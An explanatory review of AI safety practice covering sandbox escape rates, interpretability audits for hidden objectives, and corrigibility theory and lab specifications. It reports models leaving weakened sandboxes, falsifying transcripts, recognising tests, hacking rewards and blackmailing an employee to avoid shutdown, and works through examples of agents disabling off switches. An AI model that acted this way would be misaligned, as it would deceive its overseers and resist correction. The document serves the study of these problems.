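Researchers disagree about how much the incidents reveal about the models. In an interview for Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute emphasised the role of the people who set up the tests: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She worries more about people who deliberately give capable agents the means to do harm. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, emphasised instead that the models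 kept choosing routes their operators had not authorised. He said labs have billions of dollars at stake in preventing this and still cannot.

Later evidence favours Hobbhahn, at least for Mythos 5. AISI (2026) reported in October that the rate of attacks did not fall when it replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no part in the test. Yet when asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. A mistaken belief that everything was fictional therefore cannot fully explain the behaviour. Mitchell's point still matters for prevention, because the same model could not have reached anyone without an internet connection.

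Newer models seem less likely to leave a sandbox. Anthropic tests this with a deliberately weakened sandbox, counting how often a model uses credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39 percent of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But labs run some tests thousands of times, and at 3.1 percent, a thousand runs in a sandbox this weak would still produce about 31 cases.

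The figures measure how often a model exploits a faulty sandbox, not how hard a sound one is to break. They may also make Mythos 5.2 look better than it is, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. AISI found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in another test, a pre-release version of the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

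Training also affects how inclined a model is to escape. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the model then tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. This supports the view shared by Yudkowsky and the containment researchers that isolation should be a backup for a system that already behaves well.

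As of December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have reinterpreted boxing as a practice for research and testing. Both say they use sandboxes for this work, and Anthropic has made its sandboxes much stricter since the summer. For released products, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all ignored the advice. OpenAI and Anthropic sell agents that work on the open internet, whereas an oracle would only answer questions. Google DeepMind has also released models that act on the web, and its stated security levels concern the theft of model weights.

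### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

Some people at the labs now want to return to a kind of isolation. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, which had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

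One proposal is to reserve future frontier models for internal use and give outsiders access through products for particular fields, such as science and mathematics. This resembles Drexler's AI services, with the lab acting as an intermediary between the public and the model. It would keep the strongest models away from criminals and careless users while still letting customers benefit from much of what the models can do.

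Keeping a model for internal use would not isolate it, because a lab that uses its strongest model for its own research gives that model access to some of the most sensitive computers in the industry. Internal use also means that fewer outsiders see how a model fails, and it leaves a few companies in control of the most powerful systems. The employees' fears are hard to check because the sources were anonymous and the public cannot examine the models.

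OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic disputed the premise, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Its spokesperson said the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of a model. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even at a cost. Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more time for security. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) had reported in September that both companies were slowing some releases and pausing some training, but neither was stopping altogether.

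## Tools for seeing inside AI models

Tests alone cannot show how a model will behave in real use, so some early advisers wanted people to be able to look inside an AI system and see what it computes. The leading labs have worked for years on tools for this, and Anthropic now uses them on its models before release. But no lab is publicly known to have held back a model because of what these tools found.

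### Readable designs or tools for unreadable ones

The early literature contains two different recommendations about transparency. One was to build whatever kind of network works and develop tools for studying it. A 2018 review by Everitt and colleagues listed some early attempts at such tools. DeepMind's Psychlab put game-playing agents through tests borrowed from psychology, and the results led to a simple improvement in one agent. Other researchers mapped the internal activity of an Atari-playing network to see how it represented its strategies.

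The other recommendation was to choose a design that people can understand, even if it is less capable. Yudkowsky made this part of the "adequate" level on his 2017 scale, where everyone on the project understands that "capability often trades off against transparency". He expected the first safe AGI to be much weaker than it could have been, because its designers would have made many such trades. He thought that for at least a year, anyone with the code could reverse the trades and get a far more powerful and deadly system. This was one reason he wanted projects to be secretive and well ahead of their rivals. He thought developers could choose transparency every time and take ten or more extra years only if there were a single global project without competitors, a scenario he labelled "unrealistic".

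The first recommendation costs a lab some researchers and computing power. The second could cost it its place among the leading labs.

### From pictures of neurons to sparse autoencoders

Each layer of a neural network turns one long list of numbers into another. These numbers, called activations, are not something people can understand by reading them. One early way to interpret them was feature visualisation, which Olah and colleagues used to make pictures from image networks in 2017. A researcher picks one neuron, starts with an image of random noise, and repeatedly makes small changes to the pixels so that the neuron responds more strongly. The noise gradually becomes a picture of what the neuron detects, such as fur or wheels.

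Some neurons seemed to detect several unrelated things. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes the most famous example, a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs several concepts into the same neurons. If so, researchers have to separate those concepts before they can interpret the network's activations.

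A sparse autoencoder is a second network that does the unpacking. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies of the method and give its usual form. Let *h* be the list of activations at one point in the model. An encoder turns *h* into a list of feature strengths, usually a much longer one:

*z* = *f*(*h*)

A decoder then tries to rebuild the activations from the features:

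*ĥ* = *b* + *Dz*

Each column of *D* is the direction that belongs to one feature, and *b* is a fixed offset. Training minimises the average of this loss:

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ*Ω(*z*)

The first term penalises errors in reconstructing *h*, and the second penalises using many features at once. Ω(*z*) is often the sum of the feature strengths, and *λ* sets the weight of this penalty.

Suppose that *h* = (3, 4), *b* is zero, and the autoencoder has three features: "French" with direction (1, 0), "law" with direction (0, 1), and "French law" with direction (0.6, 0.8). One kind of encoder scores each feature by how well its direction matches *h*, which gives 3, 4 and 5, and keeps only the highest score. So *z* = (0, 0, 5), and the decoder rebuilds *h* perfectly, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Using "French" and "law" together, with *z* = (3, 4, 0), would also rebuild *h* perfectly. But if *λ* = 0.1,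 the penalty is 0.7 for the pair and 0.5 for the single feature, so training favours the single feature. A researcher can now read "French law" instead of two numbers. In a real model, *h* has thousands of numbers, and people or other AI models have to work out what each feature means from the texts that activate it.

The example also shows two weaknesses that Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss. The "French" feature has a strength of zero even though the text is about something French, because a more specific feature has absorbed it. An auditor who watches only a "deception" feature could miss deception in the same way. The penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. Reducing the strength from 5 to 4.95 adds an error of 0.0025 but lowers the penalty by 0.005, so the total loss is lower even though the strength is less accurate.

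To test whether a feature affects what the model does, researchers change its strength, turning *z* into *z′*, and add *D*(*z′* − *z*) to the original activations. This preserves whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. If the model's behaviour changes as predicted, the feature can influence that behaviour, but the model may not normally use the feature for the task. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment in which an edit changed the model's answer through a route that was inactive before the edit.

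### Circuit tracing

Features show what a model represents at one point, but not how it gets from a question to an answer. In March 2025 Anthropic introduced circuit tracing for this purpose on its Transformer Circuits Thread, the website where its interpretability team publishes, and applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. It has five steps:

1. Replace parts of the model with an approximation built from readable features.
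2. Run one prompt and record which features become active.
3. Calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer.
4. Remove the weak connections and group similar features, so that the resulting graph is small enough to read.
5. Change some features in the original model and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

In one example, researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Texas becoming active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced those features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model was therefore identifying the state and then its capital, not just recalling a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

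A graph like this covers a single prompt with a short answer, whereas an agent may work for hours. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them only about syntax. They tried averaging the activations over a whole turn of a conversation before applying the autoencoder. An AI judge preferred the averaged features as a description of the turn 77 percent of the time. But given the averaged features, the judge could pick the right turn out of ten only 74 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for the ordinary features.

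### Searching for planted flaws

To test whether such tools can uncover a dangerous goal, researchers need a model whose goal they already know. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective of pleasing the automated scoring systems that companies use in training, including by exploiting their errors. Four teams that did not know the objective had three days to find it. The three teams with the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed. The successful teams searched the training data as well as using sparse autoencoders, so the exercise is better evidence for giving auditors deep access than for any one tool.

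In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison, using an AI agent as the auditor. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and secret geopolitical loyalties, in copies of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess, which gave 56 models. The auditor, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per run, and one correct guess counted as success.

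| What the auditor had in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Prompts that make the model write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Control over the first words of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Changes to the model's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

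None of the three best tools looks inside the model. On the easiest group of models, the tools that do look inside raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average. They made almost no difference on models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations, and sparse autoencoders helped little on any group. The gains were small partly because the auditor sometimes had good evidence but failed to use it or to separate it from noise. A skilled person might do better but could not read hundreds of thousands of transcripts.

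Anthropic has since had better results with a different tool. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another copy to rebuild the activation from that description. The pair earns a higher reward the more closely the rebuilt activation matches the original. In a test on a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than agents with the baseline tools, and could succeed without seeing the training data.

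The descriptions are easy to read, but training doesn't directly reward them for being true. The critical essay *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given description, and that the describing model may make up thoughts the other model never had. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used independent methods to check the cases they presented. Auditors would have to check any alarming description the same way before acting on it.

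### What the tools have contributed before releases

The clearest practical success came in 2025, before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts that the model showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, because it had become much better at recognising tests. A team led by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic calculated the difference between the activations produced by two contrasting prompts, which gave them a steering vector for awareness of being tested. When they subtracted this vector from the model's activations during the tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 percent.

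Subtracting a vector can have side effects, so some of the 8 percent may come from the intervention itself. Still, Anthropic learned from the experiment that its perfect score was misleading. It published the result and released the model.

Interpretability has become a regular part of Anthropic's system cards since then. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, natural language autoencoders detected cases where the model internally treated a situation as a test without saying so. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder with features such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", according to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of its methods. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits could catch models it had trained to sabotage the company openly. A model that hid its intentions would be harder to catch.

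An investigator with interpretability tools examined every transcript from the automated audit of Mythos 5.2. A judge model then scored how far an internal sense of being tested had shaped Mythos 5.2's choices. The score was at least 6 out of 10 in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Anyone deciding on a release would need that estimate most of all, and the Sonnet 4.5 experiment had at least provided a rough one.

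OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach could have used such evidence too. Staff of METR and Redwood Research spent six days at the company and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that the agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's 51-page report and found no mention of interpretability in either. METR could not examine the main model afterwards, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Activations would have been harder for the agents to falsify than transcripts, though Henry accepts that the tools for reading activations from such a long episode are still immature.

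### Google DeepMind's change of course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and in 2025 decided to give them lower priority. The team thinks it was wrong to judge the autoencoders by how accurately they rebuilt activations with a given number of features, because nobody knew how much accuracy was enough. It learned more from practical tests. For example, it had expected classifiers based on sparse autoencoder features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The autoencoders were still useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as an internal signal for whether the model knows anything about a person.

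In December 2025 the team went further and gave up complete reverse-engineering of networks as its main goal. It now picks practical problems and tries the simplest methods first, including reading the model's written reasoning. János Kramár, who co-wrote the 2017 containment guidelines, also co-wrote the December post. Neel Nanda, who runs the team, had already explained his own change of mind in a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin. According to the episode summary, the hope is to pick up 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time and use other safety methods to fill the gaps.

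Some outside results support the team's doubts. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a comparison of ways to control which language a model answers in. In that comparison, a direction taken straight from the activations scored 84.5 and one from a sparse autoencoder scored 42.3. The two methods were applied at different layers, so the autoencoder may not explain the whole gap.

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the image network that had convinced most researchers, including him, that superposition was real. He thinks the network looked tangled because its architecture was flawed and researchers' tools were weak. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He presents his explanation as a working hypothesis.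 If it also holds for language models, researchers can study neurons directly and may not need sparse autoencoders.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested single neurons in open language models. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons could also steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods.

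The essay on the "pragmatic interpretability trap" objects that if interpretability has to beat simpler methods on practical tasks, as in Google DeepMind's solution, only the research that does so will survive, even if nobody understands the models any better. Google DeepMind responds that a practical task can itself test understanding. A researcher who knows why a model behaves deceptively should be able to predict which small change to the prompt will stop the deception.

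### Amodei's target for 2027

In April 2025 Dario Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Anthropic aimed to have interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. That deadline is either weeks or about a year away, depending on whether "by 2027" means the start or the end of the year. Anthropic has not announced meeting the target, and the published results suggest that it has not. In *AuditBench*, which several Anthropic researchers co-wrote, the tools that look inside models found fewer than half of the planted behaviours on average, even in the easiest group.

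*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus from fully understanding how networks work to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now especially favours detecting misalignment that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It has also helped investigate Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, where it was important to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

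This is not necessarily a retreat from Amodei's target, because a lab can detect a problem without understanding the whole network, as the Sonnet 4.5 experiment showed. Lindsey also explains that the task is becoming more urgent because Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Its developers can therefore learn less from reading what it writes.

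### Whether research alone counts as adoption

All three leading labs publish interpretability research, but they differ in what they share and how they use it.

| Lab | What it has published | Documented use on its own models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Circuit tracing, natural language autoencoders and other methods, some with code | Audits before release, system cards, incident investigations |
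| Google DeepMind | Gemma Scope, and critical reviews of its own methods | Studies of why models resist shutdown; misuse detectors in Gemini |
| OpenAI | Research on sparse autoencoders and sparse networks | Little before Goodfire joined its embedded assessors in November 2026 |

In 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models. It lets outsiders study those models without paying to train their own autoencoders. Anthropic does not release Claude's weights, so outsiders cannot repeat its experiments on Claude, but it has released versions of some tools for other companies' open models. For instance, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) published the code for an improved "Jacobian lens", which shows the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers.

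The early advice was to develop tools, since hardly any existed, and by that standard all three labs have adopted it as of December 2026. One could object that the purpose was to learn whether a system is safe before relying on it, and that a company can publish papers for years without using them in a decision. Anthropic best meets this objection, because it examines the models it sells and has reported an unwelcome result. The evidence for OpenAI is weaker because it is mostly research papers.

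None of the three has published a rule that a model must pass an interpretability test before release. Such a rule could do harm today, because a tool that misses half of the planted behaviours could let a dangerous model pass. But a finding like the 8 percent for Sonnet 4.5 is real evidence even if the tool is unreliable, and labs could already commit to delaying a release until they have explained such a finding.

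### Transparent designs

The same labs have studied transparent designs but have not followed the advice to use them for their leading models. In 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each part connects to only a few others and people can trace what that part does. They estimate that such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. Google DeepMind's team likewise sees no sign that models designed to be readable will become efficient enough for frontier use.

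Given that trade-off, if only one lab followed Yudkowsky's advice, it would fall far behind, as he expected. But if Cammarata is right, the trade-off is less severe than either of them assumed in the 2010s, because the changes that made his image networks readable were ones engineers had introduced to make deep networks learn better.

Labs have also faced a version of this choice in which transparency required a much smaller sacrifice. Models that write out their reasoning gave developers a kind of transparency nobody had planned in 2017. As that transparency declined, a lab that prioritized it would have accepted a less capable model to keep the reasoning readable, but OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5.2 despite the decline.

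## Research on AI that accepts correction and shutdown

Developers who find a fault in an AI system need the system to let them fix it. Some early advisers doubted that a capable agent would let them, so they recommended research on corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction. They hoped for a mathematical design that would give an agent no reason to resist. Researchers have since found several partial solutions, but OpenAI and Anthropic instead describe the disposition in a document and train their models to have it.

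### Why an agent would resist

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it does at least four things:

1. It tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It repairs safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least reports the fault.
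4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds other agents.

In October 2014, before OpenAI existed, MIRI released a paper on corrigibility in a blog post, *New paper* (2014), and presented it as a new problem area.

An ordinary program stops when its programmer stops it, but an agent capable enough to consider ways of preventing this might not. For example, suppose a delivery robot earns one point per parcel and expects to deliver 100 more. Its owners plan to switch it off before it delivers any of them, and disabling the switch would take as long as two deliveries. The robot would earn 98 points by disabling the switch and none by leaving it alone, so it disables it. It would do this even without a fear of death, because almost any goal is easier to achieve by staying switched on.

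The same reasoning applies if the programmers want to replace the agent's goal *U* with a better one, *U\**. The agent judges the replacement by *U*, and by that standard it is usually a bad idea. This is true even if the agent understands that its programmers meant to give it *U\** all along, in which case it has a reason to hide the discrepancy from them.

Soares and colleagues considered two simple remedies and rejected both. The first is to penalise deception. But an agent with a reason to mislead people would then look for ways to influence them that the programmers' definition of "deception" doesn't cover. Even if it found none, the programmers would have built a machine that searches for ways to harm them. Soares and colleagues compared the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread, which leaves the original design fault in place.

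The second remedy is to make the agent unsure of its goal, so that it keeps learning from people. This does not make the agent accept correction if it is unsure only about how to achieve the goal, and not about whether the goal is right. For example, an agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction, whatever that turns out to require, might start drugging people and study whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop the drugging.

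"Corrigibility" (2015) said that failing to produce corrigible agents seemed sufficient reason to give up on a project or a whole approach.

### Utility indifference

Soares and colleagues simplified the problem to an agent with a shutdown button so that they could study it mathematically. The agent takes an action *a₁*, observes *o*, which includes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and then takes a second action *a₂*. One utility function, *Uₙ*, describes the agent's normal goal and may contain mistakes. Another, *Uₛ*, rewards it for shutting down.

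The obvious design uses the agent's normal utility function, *Uₙ*, if nobody presses the button and gives a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. If the agent expects 8 points from its normal work, a shutdown reward of 3 gives it a reason to prevent the press, while a reward of 20 gives it a reason to provoke one, perhaps by doing something alarming. To avoid both incentives, the reward has to match what the agent would otherwise expect to receive, which changes as its prospects change.

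Utility indifference, a technique from Stuart Armstrong, adjusts the payment automatically:

*U*(*a₁*, *o*, *a₂*) = *Uₙ*(*a₁*, *o*, *a₂*) if nobody presses the button

*U*(*a₁*, *o*, *a₂*) = *Uₛ*(*a₁*, *o*, *a₂*) + *f*(*a₁*) if somebody does

The correction *f* makes the two cases equal in expectation:

*f*(*a₁*) = E[*Uₙ* | not pressed; *a₁*] − E[*Uₛ* | pressed; *a₁*]

If the agent expects 8 points from working and 1 from shutting down, *f* adds 7 points when somebody presses the shutdown button, so the agent expects 8 points either way. Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent shuts down when the button is pressed, and that beforehand it will not give up any normal utility just to make a press more or less likely.

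They also proved that the design fails in two ways. Suppose the agent runs a building site and writes the software for the heavy machinery. It could spend a little extra time making the machines halt when somebody presses the button. It will not do so, because *f* compensates it for whatever it loses in the shutdown case. When the button is pressed, the agent stops but the machines keep running.

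The other flaw is that the agent can gain by having its button pressed after bad luck. Suppose a coin toss gives the agent 10 points for heads and none for tails. If the agent simply watches, it expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected value of the "not pressed" case would rise to 10. Because *f* gives the agent the same amount when the arm presses the button, the agent builds the arm. An agent that cannot reach its button might instead commit itself to doing something destructive after bad luck, so that people press the button.

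Even a perfect formula would not settle what counts as shutting down. An agent that immediately stops controlling a crane may endanger people nearby, but shutdown may take days if an agent must first take down everything it has built. Soares and colleagues concluded that the problem was "wide open" and that solving it might require abandoning utility maximisation altogether.

### Safe interruptibility

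An agent can also learn to resist interruption without reasoning about it, if interruptions reduce its reward. In 2016, Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Armstrong defined a safely interruptible agent as one that learns neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them (MIRI, *New paper safely interruptible agents*, 2016). They proved that Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, already has this property, and that a similar algorithm, Sarsa, needs only a small change to gain it.

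Both algorithms estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*), the long-run value of taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step they move the estimate towards a target made of the reward just received, *r*, and the estimated value of what comes next, which a factor *γ* discounts because it lies in the future:

Q-learning: *r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)

Sarsa: *r* + *γQ*(*s′*, *a′*)

Q-learning uses the best action available in the next situation, while Sarsa uses the action that actually follows, including one that a person forces on the agent.

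A hypothetical warehouse robot can earn 6 points by sorting boxes indoors or 10 by fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, people carry the robot back in before it earns anything. Ignoring the discount on future rewards, the learning algorithm Sarsa estimates the value of going outside at 5, the average of 10 and 0, so the robot learns to stay indoors and avoid the place where people interrupt it. Another algorithm, Q-learning, estimates the value at 10 because it assumes the robot will take the best action outside, which is fetching a box, so the robot keeps going out. Replacing the forced action in Sarsa's update target with the action the agent would have chosen itself fixes the problem. The proofs also require limits on how often people interrupt, because an agent can't learn if it never finishes anything.

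Q-learning has this property because the agent behaves as if it will always act optimally in future, and so disregards the possibility that people will change its software. Everitt and colleagues class this as "ignorance". The agent therefore has no reason either to break the button or to keep it working. The result also matters less for today's language models. Labs mostly train these with methods that, like Sarsa, learn from what the model actually did, and a model can learn about its own shutdown by reading an email rather than by trial and error.

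### The off-switch game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley tried to give an agent an incentive to keep its off switch. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot is designed to satisfy one human's preferences but is uncertain what they are. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose a robot is considering an action worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching itself off yields 0. If the robot defers to a human who always judges correctly, the human allows the good action and stops the bad one, so deferring yields 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot therefore has an incentive to let the human keep a working switch, because the human's decision gives it information it lacks.

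A real overseer can make mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly with probability *q*, whether the action is good or bad, the robot gets the good result less often and sometimes gets the bad one, so deferring yields 6(1 − *q*) − 8*q* = 6 − 14*q*. The table shows how the robot's choice changes as it becomes more confident that the action is good.

| Chance that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring | Deferring is best while *q* is below about |
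|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 − 14*q* | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 − 11*q* | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*q* | 0.02 |

A robot with a confidence of 0.6 and a very unreliable overseer switches itself off. At a confidence of 0.9, it acts without asking if the overseer errs more than about 18 percent of the time, and at 0.99 that threshold falls to 2 percent. Acting without asking is sensible if the robot's confidence is justified, but people need to be able to stop a robot that is 99 percent sure because of a programming error. In 2018, Everitt and colleagues recorded a dispute over whether such disobedience is a merit or a defect. The answer depends on whether the robot or its overseer is more likely to be wrong.

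The game also assumes away much of the difficulty. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that its result depends on an agent that already tries to maximise a human's utility, which nobody knows how to build. The satisfaction-maximising agent in the 2015 paper is also uncertain, but about the wrong thing, so its uncertainty does not make it defer.

### Partial solutions since 2017

Later researchers repaired some of these designs. Ryan Carey found in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) that the timing of the compensation matters. If an agent receives the reward it would have expected once it has reached the button, it can still benefit by choosing a path on which nobody has a button to press, or by turning itself into an agent without one. Koen Holtman offered another formal design in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) and noted that the 2015 designs did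 not make an agent pass its shutdown behaviour on to the agents it builds.

Carey and Tom Everitt, who by then worked at DeepMind, reviewed the field in *Human Control* (2023). They found that no algorithm met all of Soares and colleagues' criteria, although the approach behind the off-switch game did so in some toy problems. One newer method, causal indifference, at least gives the agent a reason to stay prepared for shutdown and to avoid building agents that people cannot correct. *Corrigibility Transformation* describes a procedure applicable to any goal, with an extension that covers new agents.

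*Absolutist AI* (2023) describes the research as having reached "something of an impasse", because balancing an agent between two outcomes is nearly impossible. It proposes giving AI systems strict duties instead of a single quantity to maximise. An agent with a duty to obey the shutdown button doesn't need to be balanced in this way. But it will be motivated to look for loopholes, so its developers have to specify the duty precisely and make sure that training instils it, which makes corrigibility part of the general problem of alignment.

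Academics are still working on the formal problem. Nayebi (2026) restated the 2015 criteria at a workshop in January and argued that they matter because corrigibility does not require developers to specify all of human values first. If a system stays open to correction, developers can fix what they got wrong.

### What the labs tell their models about stopping

The leading labs' documents nearly match the proposal for strict duties. Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in 2023 as a list of principles, and replaced it in January 2026 with a much longer account of the character it wants Claude to have. In the 2026 version, Anthropic ranks safety above Claude's other values when they conflict. Safety here mainly means not undermining legitimate human oversight. Claude may object to an instruction or refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not use deception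 or sabotage to get its way, and it should not resist shutdown or retraining.

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its GPT models to behave. In an earlier version, from August 2026, OpenAI already told models not to aim to avoid shutdown. In October OpenAI reorganised the document around five values and added a separate principle on human oversight, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report. The principle uses the word "corrigible" and covers all four parts of the 2015 definition. OpenAI placed it at the "root" level, where developers and users cannot override it.

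| Corrigible agent, 2015 | OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tolerates or helps with correction and shutdown | GPT cooperates when authorised people monitor, correct, replace or shut it down, and obeys orders to pause or stop |
| Does not manipulate or deceive its programmers | GPT does not hide or falsify relevant information |
| Repairs or reports broken safety measures | GPT flags signs of misalignment or weakened oversight |
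| Preserves control over the agents it builds | The duty extends to people's control over future models, and GPT may not get around restrictions by delegating |

OpenAI also departs from the off-switch game, in which a robot stops deferring once it is confident enough. OpenAI tells GPT that its judgement may be wrong even when GPT is confident, and that it does not override the legitimate decisions of the people in charge. If GPT disagrees, it should say so through proper channels. This approach loses some good outcomes when the model is right, but keeps it under human control when it is confidently wrong.

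OpenAI also added to its Model Spec that GPT should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when a task looks like a simulation, unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise. OpenAI reasons that its safety measurements are useful only if a model behaves the same way in training, in tests and in ordinary use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, welcomed the oversight section but found it odd that OpenAI mentions only side effects, since direct effects can be just as real.

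The two companies agree almost completely on what a model should do when told to stop, but differ more in how they try to get it to comply. Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as a set of rules of action and Anthropic's constitution as an appeal to character and virtue, and thinks the October revision widened the contrast. Rules are easier to check. Good character may also cover situations nobody foresaw, but a model with strong values of its own could find moral grounds for disobeying, which helps explain why Anthropic ranks safety above the model's other values. Under either approach, the model still has to judge whether an order comes from someone with the authority to give it, and could avoid complying by deciding that it doesn't.

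Both documents are written policies, the second-weakest grade of evidence. OpenAI admits that its released models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026).

### Teaching Claude Why

Tests in 2025 and 2026 found that models from several companies sometimes took harmful steps to avoid shutdown in fictional scenarios. They also found that newer Claude models no longer did so in the best-known scenario, and Anthropic credits this to changes in its safety training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic made those changes and which of them worked. OpenAI has since made cooperation with shutdown a root-level rule.

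In that scenario, a model that handles a company's email learns that an employee called Kyle is about to decommission it and is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless Kyle called off the shutdown. One model, instructed to serve American interests, repeated the 2015 paper's argument almost word for word, writing in its reasoning that "my decommissioning would end my ability to do so".

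The researchers mostly gave extra training to Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose initial training came before the test was published. They averaged the results of three tests, in which the model had a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research, or frame someone for a crime. Without extra training, Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of cases. The table shows the rate after training on different examples. A token is a word or part of a word.

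| Extra training examples | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| A model behaves well in scenarios like the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| It also explains its ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More examples with such reasoning | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| A model advises a person who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

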